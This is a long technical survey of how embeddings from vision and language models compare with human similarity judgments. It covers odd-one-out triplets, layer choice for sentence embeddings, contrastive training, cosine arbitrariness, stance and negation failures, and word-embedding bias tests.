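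A model's architecture and size made almost no difference to how often it agreed with people. NASNet-L classifies ImageNet photographs far better than AlexNet, but agrees with people only about one percentage point more often. Across all models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10. When the researchers made triplets in which two images shared a broad category and the third did not, better classifiers picked the third image more often (r = 0.70), so the format of the task doesn't explain the weak correlation.

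The training objective mattered more. Two versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their classification loss agreed with people on 45.8% and 52.8% of triplets. Among models trained without labels, SimCLR agreed with people more often than SwAV, although SwAV was the better classifier. SimCLR learns to give two altered copies of one photograph similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of different photographs apart, while SwAV does not contrast different photographs in this way.

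The effect of training data is harder to isolate. The models with the highest transformed agreement had learned from captions or from billions of labeled images, but they also differed from the others in size or objective. A fairer comparison uses the same network trained on ImageNet and on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. The larger version raised transformed agreement from 50.5% to 56.5% for ViT-B/16, but made almost no difference for the bigger ViT-L/16 (51.4% and 51.3%).

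Agreement with people's judgments of similarity between different objects was generally highest at the end of the network. Earlier studies, in which people judged how much a photograph differs from a distorted copy of itself, found the best match in the middle layers of small networks.

### Weights learned from people's choices

The transformation multiplies every embedding $x$ by one matrix $W$ before comparing images:

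$$S'_{ij}=(Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j).$$

In the lizard example, let $W$ divide the first number by 3 and multiply the second by 1.5. The lizard becomes (1, 1.5), the fern (1, 0) and the dog (0, 1.5). The lizard's dot product is now 1 with the fern and 2.25 with the dog, so the fern is the odd one out. The softmax gives the pair of lizard and dog a probability of 0.72.

A real $W$ can also mix the numbers. CLIP ViT-L/14 describes an image with 768 numbers, so its matrix has about 590,000 entries. An algorithm adjusts these entries to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries. With so many entries, $W$ could partly memorize the objects, so the researchers split the objects into two groups and discarded every triplet with objects from both groups. This left about 433,000 triplets for training and 54,000 for testing, out of the 1.46 million choices then available.

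On objects not used to train $W$, CLIP's agreement with people rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, or from 39% to 81% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The gains for the ImageNet classifiers in the table are smaller. They are also slightly understated, because the original scores come from the better of the last two layers, while the transformed scores always come from the second-to-last.

A matrix can stretch, shrink, combine or drop directions, but it cannot add information that an embedding lacks. CLIP's embeddings must therefore contain most of what is needed to predict people's choices, but cosine similarity on the original embeddings weights that information differently. The improvement also carries over to other tasks. In the 2023 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied a matrix learned from THINGS to three other sets of images that people had compared in different ways. RSA correlations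 between CLIP ViT-L/14 and people rose from 0.26–0.36 to 0.64–0.73.

The result doesn't show that CLIP uses this information as people do, since human choices were needed to find which directions mattered. The argument is also weaker for ImageNet models, most of which stayed below 57% even after the transformation. The 2023 paper suggests that their embeddings may not capture some of the concepts people use. For example, sports-related objects were much harder for ImageNet models than for models trained on captions or billions of labeled images. A nonlinear transformation might recover more, but the 2022 study didn't test one.

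All the models trained on captions, and ViT-G/14, ended up between 60% and 61.5%. The caption models learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of this kind probably wouldn't close the gap to the ceiling. A model fitted directly to people's choices, which describes each object by 45 dimensions, reached about 64%, but it can't handle images outside its training triplets.

The new weights can also damage an embedding. After the simplest transformation, only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbor in CLIP, and average accuracy on new classes learned from five examples each fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. In 2023 the researchers added a penalty for changing which images are close together. Agreement with people stayed at 60.1%, but 76.3% of the photographs now kept their nearest neighbor and accuracy on new classes rose to 69.9%. Two embeddings can agree with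 people equally often on random triplets but arrange similar images very differently, because random triplets hardly test how similar images are arranged.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) collected new choices from 473 people to test broad and fine distinctions separately. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some three members of one category, and some tested where a category ends. The table gives the range across the models before and after they were trained on human-like choices.

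| Triplets | Original models | After training | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(The 93.7% is probably a misprint for 92.7%, because the paper reports a slight improvement for that model, to 93.2%.)

The original models were good at detecting category boundaries, which is close to what classifiers learn to do. They were worst at comparing broadly different things. In one model, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, color or background. The paper describes the models as good at local structure and poor at global structure, but most of them also did poorly on comparisons within a category.

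The last column shows how often one person's choice matches the majority, like the human average in the experiment on words. It is not a ceiling like the one in THINGS, because a model can score higher without judging similarity better than people.

The researchers started with a large vision model whose embeddings they had transformed to fit THINGS. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of people's choices on THINGS, where the ceiling for the larger data set was 66.7%. They then sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters by their transformed embeddings and formed triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Other models were trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these triplets. This training changes the whole network, so its gains don't show that a model already had the information, whereas gains from a single matrix do. The triplets also emphasize differences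 between clusters, which may be why broad comparisons improved most.

Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer over triplets they find hard, so Muttenthaler and colleagues correlated response times with how evenly each model spread its probabilities over the three pairs. For broad comparisons, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In the experiment on words, by contrast, the layers' preferences did little to predict where people disagreed. In the image study, the teacher had learned how uncertain people were as well as what they chose.

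### Dimensions that many models share

The gain from new weights suggests that the original cosine weights some directions too heavily. Results from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, may show which ones. For each of 162 vision models, they computed the similarities among 22,248 photographs, 12 for each THINGS object. They then broke each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and gave every photograph a value of zero or more on each dimension. Animals might have high values on one dimension and red things on another.

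A dimension counts as *universal* if other models have a dimension with high values for the same photographs. To measure this, the researchers took every two models and paired the dimensions of one with those of the other. A dimension's score is the average squared cosine between its values and those of its partners, corrected for chance. They then divided each model's dimensions at the median score and used each half separately to choose the odd one out.

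The universal half matched 42% of people's choices and the model-specific half 37%. Guessing would match a third, so the universal half's gain over chance was more than twice as large. Both scores are low compared with the roughly 50% that ImageNet classifiers reach with whole embeddings. Each half leaves out much of the embedding, and the 162 models include networks trained on narrow tasks such as estimating depth. The study also found, independently of the split, that models with more universal dimensions agreed with people more often (r = 0.76).

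People also found the universal dimensions easier to interpret. Raters looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension and said whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones.

Yet universal dimensions don't contribute more to a model's own similarities than model-specific ones do. Removing a dimension of either kind from a model's table lowers accuracy by about the same amount. An ordinary cosine therefore mixes dimensions that match people's choices with dimensions that mostly don't, and much of the gain from $W$ may come from shrinking the latter. Training nine models on human-like choices made eight of them more universal, which is consistent with this explanation. A more direct test would check whether $W$ shrinks the model-specific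 dimensions.

Comparing whole tables of similarities can hide such differences. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that RSA often misses a property that explains little of the variation in a table, and that separating the dimensions first makes the property easier to detect.

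Architecture and size did not predict how universal a model's dimensions were, just as they did not predict its agreement with people. ImageNet accuracy did not predict universality either. The training objective had a clear effect in a group of 23 networks that shared an architecture and training images. Those trained to recognize objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

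### Captions as a filter

A caption also leaves out much of an image: it may mention a train, hills and a cloudy sky, but not the exact texture of the grass. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, tested whether what a caption keeps is closer to how people compare images. They used 100 photographs of everyday scenes that eight people had arranged on a screen by similarity. Five vision-language models (which take images and text) each wrote a set of captions, and crowdworkers wrote a sixth. Five language models trained only on text then turned every caption into an embedding.

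The researchers used RSA to measure how closely the captions' embeddings and the features of six image models matched people's arrangements. The best caption embeddings matched them better than any of the image features did. These embeddings came from detailed captions written by Pixtral or Qwen2.5-VL and embedded by one of the two dedicated embedding models, Qwen3 Embedding or KaLM Embedding. Ordinary generative language models did worse with the same captions.

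For both embedding models, the match peaked past the middle of the network but before the end. It peaked in the layers that best predicted the brain activity of people looking at the images, which were layers 26 to 29 in Qwen3 Embedding and 31 to 35 in KaLM Embedding. The peak came just after layers where the embeddings vary in an unusually large number of independent ways, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is processing grammar and meaning. In the vision models of the 2022 study, by contrast, the match peaked at the end.

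The study's results are good evidence that captions preserve much of the information people use to compare images, but weaker evidence that language models represent scenes better than vision models do. The study compared 30 combinations of captions and language models with only six image models, and it chose the best layer for each person using the same data it used for scoring. It also did not reweight the image features. On other image sets, reweighting raised CLIP's correlation with people's judgments by a factor of nearly two or more, so a reweighted image model might well beat the captions.

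An earlier experiment on 100 scenes and captions from the same collection supports both points. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people arrange the images by similarity and, in a separate session, the captions. The average arrangements of images and captions correlated at 0.78. The correlation between individuals was only 0.16, so averaging removed much personal variation and noise. But an image network trained to predict caption embeddings matched people's arrangements of the images better than the caption embeddings themselves did. The network had learned from language which visual information to use, and it still received the image as input.

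### Asking a model directly

Researchers can also ask a model in words which image is the odd one out. The 2024 study on levels of abstraction gave its triplets to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models from 2025 that accept images. They did about as well as the better original vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the models trained on human-like choices. The Gemini models had far greater general ability than any of the vision models, so that ability can't have helped much on this task.

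Studdiford and colleagues compared language models with human choices that also come from THINGS, so the people had seen photographs, while the models were given only names. Models that had also trained on images did not match the human choices any better. After the researchers accounted for other properties, these models agreed with people slightly less, though the sample included few such models.

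In a few model families with published intermediate versions, agreement rose during the stages of instruction tuning in which models learned from example answers and from preferences between answers. It changed little when they trained on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

The models' answers matched people's more closely for furniture and containers than for animals and food. In the 2022 study, by contrast, food and animals were among the concepts that vision models' embeddings captured best. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Studdiford and colleagues compared objects within each category, while the 2022 study used triplets of mixed objects.

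## Sentence embeddings from the middle and the end of a model

A language model computes an activation for every token of a sentence at every layer, but a search engine or clustering program needs a single vector for the whole sentence. To get one, researchers choose a layer and a way to combine its token activations. They can also train the model further so that related texts have output embeddings that are close together.

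### From many tokens to one vector

*Mean pooling* averages the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of a sentence's $n$ tokens at one layer. *Last-token pooling* keeps only the last one:

$$h^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t,\qquad h^{\text{last}}=h_n.$$

Averaging word vectors ignores their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so their looked-up vectors have the same average, and the sentences differ only once attention has added context to each word. Last-token pooling uses the last token because, in a generative model, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole sentence. Its weakness is that the model also uses this activation to predict the next word.

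Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared sentence embeddings averaged over all tokens with embeddings taken from the last token, at every layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the sentence's words but means something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Averages generally did better than last tokens. The advantage was clear when the distractor named a different person or place, and smaller when it changed a detail in a picture description.

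### Contrastive training

Most dedicated embedding models start as ordinary language models and then learn from pairs of texts. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) names SBERT (2019) and SimCSE (2021) as early milestones of this *contrastive training*. For a text $q$, a partner $d^+$ that belongs with it and other texts $d_1,d_2,\dots$ that do not, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(q,d_j)/\tau}}.$$

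The fraction is a softmax, like the one that turned image similarities into choice probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies differences between the cosines.

Suppose $q$ asks whether dogs can eat grapes. Its cosine is 0.8 with a passage that answers the question, 0.7 with a passage about dogs eating grass, and 0.2 with one about tax law. With $\tau=0.1$, the fraction is $2981/(2981+1097+7)=0.73$ and the loss is 0.31. Training raises the first cosine and lowers the other two. It pushes the grass passage away about 150 times as hard as the tax passage, because a negative that is already far from $q$ has almost no effect on training.

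The negatives are often the partners of other texts in the same training batch, and most of those are about a different topic. A model can therefore get a low loss by learning to recognize topics. To learn finer distinctions, it needs *hard negatives*, which resemble $q$ in topic and wording but don't belong with it.

The training pairs therefore determine in what respect two texts count as similar. Goodman complained that the word "similar" leaves this open. One version of SimCSE runs the same sentence through the network twice with different random noise and pairs the two results. Other training sets pair questions with passages that answer them, or sentences with others that follow from them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that all of these mostly reward shared topics and literal meaning. In their pilot study, leading embedding models far outperformed a simple representation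 of which tokens a text contains on standard classification tasks, but barely outperformed it on seven data sets about implied meaning, speakers' attitudes, and political and social meaning.

### Middle layers of ordinary language models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's last layer gives the best sentence embeddings. They studied BERT, the generative transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They also included LLM2Vec, a family of generative models converted into embedders. The team scored embeddings from every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten of the tasks were classification, nine compared the embeddings' similarity scores with people's ratings, six were clustering, and the rest involved reordering search results or recognizing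 matching texts.

Some earlier layer beat the last one on nearly every task, and the best layer was often near the middle. They report average gains of 2% to as much as 16%. An earlier paper by the same group, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, gives exact averages for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 |
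| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 |

The gains are more informative than the number of tasks on which an earlier layer beat the last one. If Pythia 410M's 24 layers were equally good and differed only by chance, the last would still lose to at least one earlier layer on about 96% of tasks, and it actually lost on 96.6%. The gains are somewhat too high, though, because the researchers picked the best layers using the same scores they report.

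### Compression as an explanation

Skean and colleagues explain the result as a balance. By the middle of the network, the model has discarded much of the noise in its input but still keeps most of the useful information, while the last layer can become too specialized for predicting tokens. They measure compression by the entropy of a text's token activations:

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

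The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the tokens' activations, and $p_i$ is the share that lies along the $i$-th independent direction. For two tokens of equal length at right angles, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If their cosine is 0.6, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. If the two activations are identical, the entropy is 0.

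In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, entropy and related measures were strongly associated with task scores. This association is weak evidence for the explanation, since any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will tend to be associated. Mamba and BERT fit the explanation less well. Mamba's entropy is much flatter and BERT's stays high throughout, yet the researchers report that middle layers perform best in all the architectures.

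The dip may come from the very large activations that many models give to one token, often the first, rather than from compression of meaning. If that token's activation is 100 times as long as those of nine others, nearly all of the total lies along a single direction, so the entropy is close to 0 however much the other nine differ.

Image models give better evidence of a link with the training task. In four vision transformers that do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image as a language model predicts the next word, accuracy peaked in the middle. This fits the simpler idea that the last layers of a generative network mainly serve prediction. *ReverseEOL* (2026) suggests that the loss of quality may be confined to the very end. It uses prompts to draw embeddings from untuned Llama 2, Mistral and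 Qwen2 models, and compares their similarity scores with reference scores. The last layer was never the best, but the layer just before it was the best or close to it.

Rizwan and colleagues also found that the last layer is often not the best, but their results for the middle layers differ. In their newer models, scores on classification, search and sentence similarity fell at 40% to 60% of the depth, where entropy was lowest, then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few. Both studies used tasks from the same benchmark, so the different models may explain the disagreement. Compression alone is not a reliable way to identify the best layer.

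### Models trained as embedders

Contrastive training acts on a model's output vector, so one would expect it to improve the last layers most. LLM2Vec, the only trained embedder in the table above, did gain least from switching layers. Rizwan and colleagues tested two other embedders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and one built on Gemma 3. Their scores changed little through the middle layers, then rose steeply and peaked in the last few, so the claim that the middle is best doesn't hold for these models. The very last layer sometimes scored slightly below the peak.

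*GigaEmbeddings* (2025) removed the last 9 of 36 blocks from a Russian language model before training it to produce embeddings. The shortened model scored 69.1 on a Russian benchmark, against 69.3 with all 36 blocks. This shows that good embeddings don't require a particular depth. Contrastive training can apparently make an earlier layer work well as the final one.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, used the Jaccard index to measure how much each text's nearest neighbors overlapped from one layer to the next in 25 embedders and six ordinary language models. In embedders built on generative models, the average index was 0.144 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. A text's neighbors therefore change less between late layers, which may be why nearby late layers perform alike. The increase was almost as large in ordinary language models,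 at 0.121, so contrastive training is probably not the main cause. In embedders built on BERT-like models, the increase was only 0.015.

The best layer also depends on the model and the task. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested search over images of documents with a method that combines one pooled vector with separate token vectors, and varied only the layer of the token vectors. For jina-embeddings-v4, the last layer scored highest by more than 2.5 points, while for a 28-layer Qwen embedder, layer 20 scored only 0.06 points higher than the last. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) compared training Llama 2 to pool attention's value vectors across many layers with training it to average its last layer. Pooling value vectors scored 3.8 points higher on reordering search results and 2.0 higher on sentence similarity, but slightly lower on clustering and classification.

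### A rescaling that changes every cosine

Choosing the right layer doesn't guarantee that the cosines mean anything. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosines can be meaningless in matrix factorization, a method used in recommender systems. The method gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of their vectors.

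Here is an invented example with two users and three films. The second version doubles the users' first number and halves their second, and does the reverse to the films:

| | Original vector | Rescaled vector |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| User 2 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Film A | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Film B | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Film C | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Both versions predict the same scores for the three films, which are 4, 2 and 2 for user 1 and 6, 6 and 0 for user 2. But the cosine between films A and B falls from 0.89 to 0.45, while the cosine between A and C rises from 0.45 to 0.89. The film most similar to A is therefore B in one version and C in the other, and we couldn't determine which is right from any data about users' choices.

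In matrix form, if $P$ holds the user vectors and $B$ the item vectors, any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal gives

$$(PD)(BD^{-1})^{\top}=PDD^{-1}B^{\top}=PB^{\top}.$$

Whether training settles on one version depends on how it penalizes large numbers. A penalty on the product $PB^\top$ is the same for every version, because the product doesn't change. When the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items 0. If training instead penalizes the squared entries of $P$ and $B$ separately, the penalty depends on the version. In the example, the squares sum to 24 for the original vectors and 51 for the rescaled ones, so training would favor the original. This kind of penalty makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning.

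A more direct solution is to train on cosines. User 1's cosine with film B is 0.45 in the original version and 0.89 in the rescaled one, so rescaling would change a loss computed from cosines. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out that contrastive losses, including those of CLIP and the sentence-transformers library, are usually computed this way. Scaling vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine's proof does not account for some special arrangements of vectors that a rescaling leaves at length 1, but the vectors for thousands of real texts are very unlikely to form one. Steck and colleagues had also recommended training on cosines, or comparing users by their predicted scores for all items, which rescaling doesn't change.

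The problem affects ordinary language models. In most of them, the last normalization step multiplies each dimension of the final vector by a learned number before the model scores the next token. If a model has separate input and output matrices, we could double one of these numbers and halve the matching entry in every unembedding vector. The predictions would stay the same, but the cosines would change. Training may still favor some scalings over others, so this doesn't make a real model's cosines random. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from rescaling to any reversible linear change of coordinates.

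### The same topic and the opposite stance

Contrastive training removes the arbitrary scaling, but the resulting cosines still reflect the training pairs. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested searches that depend on opinion as well as topic. Each query combined a claim with an instruction, such as to find arguments attacking the claim. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best of the three embedding models tested, all of which accept such instructions.

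Even so, 39.7% of the arguments that Qwen retrieved on one test set were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If both sides had equally many arguments, a search that always found the right claim but ignored stance would get about half wrong. Removing the stance word, such as "attacking", from the query raised its cosine similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average, and by 0.024 on another data set. The increase should be clearly larger if the embeddings capture stance well.

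The researchers then trained the models with wrong-side arguments on the same claim as hard negatives. Qwen's stance errors fell from 39.7% to 2%, and removing the stance word now raised the similarity of wrong-side arguments by 0.238. But on arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen and from 7.5% to 22.6% for another model, Instructor-XL. The researchers call this "topical collapse", which is a rather strong term for Qwen's result. When they removed each word of a query in turn, the words of the claim accounted for 75% of the summed changes in similarity before training and still for 64% after.

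The trade-off arose because every negative was on the right topic, so training didn't penalize the model for ignoring the topic. When the researchers made a third of the negatives wrong in stance, a third wrong in topic and a third wrong in both, Qwen's off-topic results on a separate test set fell from 11.7% to 9.8%. They fell to 7.8% when a language model also rewrote some arguments to reverse their stance while keeping most of their words. The same changes hurt the other two models. Instructor-XL's stance errors, for example, rose from 17.5% to 31.4% with the mixed negatives. Qwen may have improved because it is larger and has enough capacity to learn both distinctions, but the three models also differ in design.

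A second model that reads the query and the document together lowered stance errors in untuned Qwen's results only from 39.7% to 38.5%. It raised them in the tuned model's results from 2% to 35.3%.

### Similar wording and similar opinions

People who run online platforms for public debate would like to group participants who agree by comparing what they write. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether embeddings can do this, using data from 1,462 participants on 11 topics. Each participant had written a text and judged statements by other people or by an AI. They checked whether, of two statements, the one a participant liked better had the higher cosine similarity with the participant's own text. Guessing would be right half the time.

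Four common embedding models were right 58% to 65% of the time. Because people who agree often use the same words, the researchers also had GPT-4o write 875 hard triplets from participants' texts. Each triplet contained a text, a rewrite that expressed the same opinion in different words, and a rewrite that reversed the opinion but kept most of the wording. One participant had written that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A rewrite that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, higher than the 0.82 for a differently worded argument for secular laws.

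| Model | Real statements | After tuning | Hard triplets | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

BGE-large put the reversed opinion closer in about 94% of the hard triplets, so wording clearly affected its embeddings more than opinion did when the two conflicted. Blair and colleagues also conclude that the apparent sensitivity to preferences on real statements comes almost entirely from wording and other features that correlate with opinion. The hard triplets don't support that broader conclusion, because GPT-4o made the conflict between wording and opinion far sharper than it is in most real pairs.

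The tuning used new triplets of the same kind, about other issues, and a contrastive loss with a single negative. It improved results on real statements by 0.8 to 3.4 points. These results are a fairer measure of its effect than the hard test, because the same GPT-4o prompt produced both that test and the training triplets.

Blair and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn a linear map from its embeddings to 20 dimensions. Distances after this map correctly predicted 77.6% of preferences between real statements and 81.1% of the hard triplets, although the map was not trained on any such triplets. As with the matrix that improved CLIP's agreement with people, the gain means that the embedding already contained the information but ordinary cosine gave it too little weight. The method needs votes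 on each topic, but about 50 labeled comparisons were enough to beat the tuned model.

### Negation and other small changes

A negation can reverse a sentence's meaning with one added word. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants using SONAR, a sentence embedding model. One sentence had "may" where the other had "may very well", and their cosine was 0.96. With one of them negated, the cosine was 0.98. One pair proves little, but it shows how little a negation can change a long sentence's embedding.

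*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in a model that matches texts with images, adding "not" to a concept moved the text's embedding by 31% of its length. The shifts had similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them, so the embedding does reflect the negation. But two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart still have a cosine of $1-0.31^2/2=0.95$, so an image that matches "dog" will usually match "not a dog" nearly as well.

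Models that match text with sounds have the same problem. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), removing the negation from a request produced a text at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was. In CLAP, one of the two models tested, the original and edited requests had a cosine similarity of 0.70 when the edit changed which sound was negated, and 0.58 when it replaced one sound with another. Both models tended to rank recordings with the unwanted sound above recordings without it.

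Other small changes cause similar errors. The trained embedders in Rizwan and colleagues' study almost always passed the triplet test when the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse when the distractor changed only a color or size, or swapped who did what to whom. Random negatives seldom differ from a text in just one such detail, so contrastive training does little to make a model sensitive to such details.

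Placing a sentence near its negation is sometimes useful. Someone searching for whether a drug causes headaches also wants to find a study reporting that it doesn't. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses a different standard in one of its tests, where a statement should score −1 with its negation, 0 with a version saying there is no evidence for it, and 1 with a more cautious version. An embedding that meets this standard could be worse for the drug search.

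### Experts' own associations

In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) let experts decide which policy statements belong together, whereas the tests so far have right answers fixed in advance. In each round, an expert placed 20 statements on a flat canvas, with similar ones close together. Six experts did this for statements, mostly in Danish, about responsible AI and the future of welfare. Another six did it on a screen for descriptions of how US government agencies use AI.

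For every three statements, the researchers asked which of two was closer to the third on the canvas, and compared the answers of two experts or of an expert and an embedding model. They scored agreement as

$$\alpha=2P-1,$$

where $P$ is the share of triplets on which the two agree. Agreement on 90% of the triplets gives 0.8, and guessing gives 0. Since some statements lie almost equally far from the third, they calculated the score at several thresholds for how clear the difference had to be. The experts reached about 0.8 once one distance was at least 3.1 times the other.

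The embedding models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The gap was 18 to 27 percentage points for the Danish statements and 16.1 for the English ones, so language explains at most part of it. Models that agreed more with the experts also tended to produce better clusters of statements (rank correlation 0.86).

The models might match other people's judgments more closely. Five of the six Danish experts worked at the same think tank, and the researchers deliberately chose panels that shared a perspective on the subject. The experts could also choose a new basis for comparison in every round, after seeing all 20 statements, whereas the models got a general instruction to cluster similar sentences and embedded each statement separately. Adding context about the data set to the instruction raised some models' scores and lowered others', and no change of instruction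 raised a score by more than 0.08.

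## Social bias measured by distance between embeddings

Word vectors also pick up stereotypes from the text they are trained on. In many sets of vectors, women's names are closer to words about family and men's names are closer to words about careers. Researchers call this *intrinsic bias* because they can measure it in the vectors alone. *Extrinsic bias* is unequal performance in an application, as when a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Many researchers tried to reduce intrinsic bias because they believed that doing so would also reduce extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this.

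### From reaction times to cosines

The most common measure of intrinsic bias is modelled on the Implicit Association Test (Greenwald et al., 1998), a psychological experiment in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairings are swapped. People are much faster in the first round, which psychologists take as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasant things. Other versions find similar differences for race, gender and age. Psychologists still disagree about what the test measures, and Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, note that its results correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report.

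Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction times with cosines. Their *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT) needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of a target word $w$ is its average cosine with $A$ minus its average cosine with $B$:

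$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation over all target words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

Here is an example with invented cosines:

| Word | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Association |
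|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| flea | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The flowers' associations average 0.15 and the insects' average −0.05. The standard deviation of all four is 0.112, so $d=0.20/0.112=1.79$, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether chance could explain the result, Caliskan and colleagues split the target words into two equal sets in every other possible way. The four words in this example allow only six splits, too few to rule out chance, but their test used 25 flowers and 25 insects, which allow far more.

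The effect size $d$ measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the bias is. If we divide all four associations by 10, $d$ is still 1.79, even though the differences between them are a tenth as large. If we instead add 0.2 to each association, $d$ is also unchanged, even though every insect is now closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and reproduced every human association they looked for. The table gives some of the effect sizes.

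| Targets | Attributes | People | GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Math, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

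The vectors' figure of 1.81 for careers doesn't mean that they are more biased than people, because it depends on how much words vary, while the human figure depends on how much people vary. The paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the vectors to an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differ.

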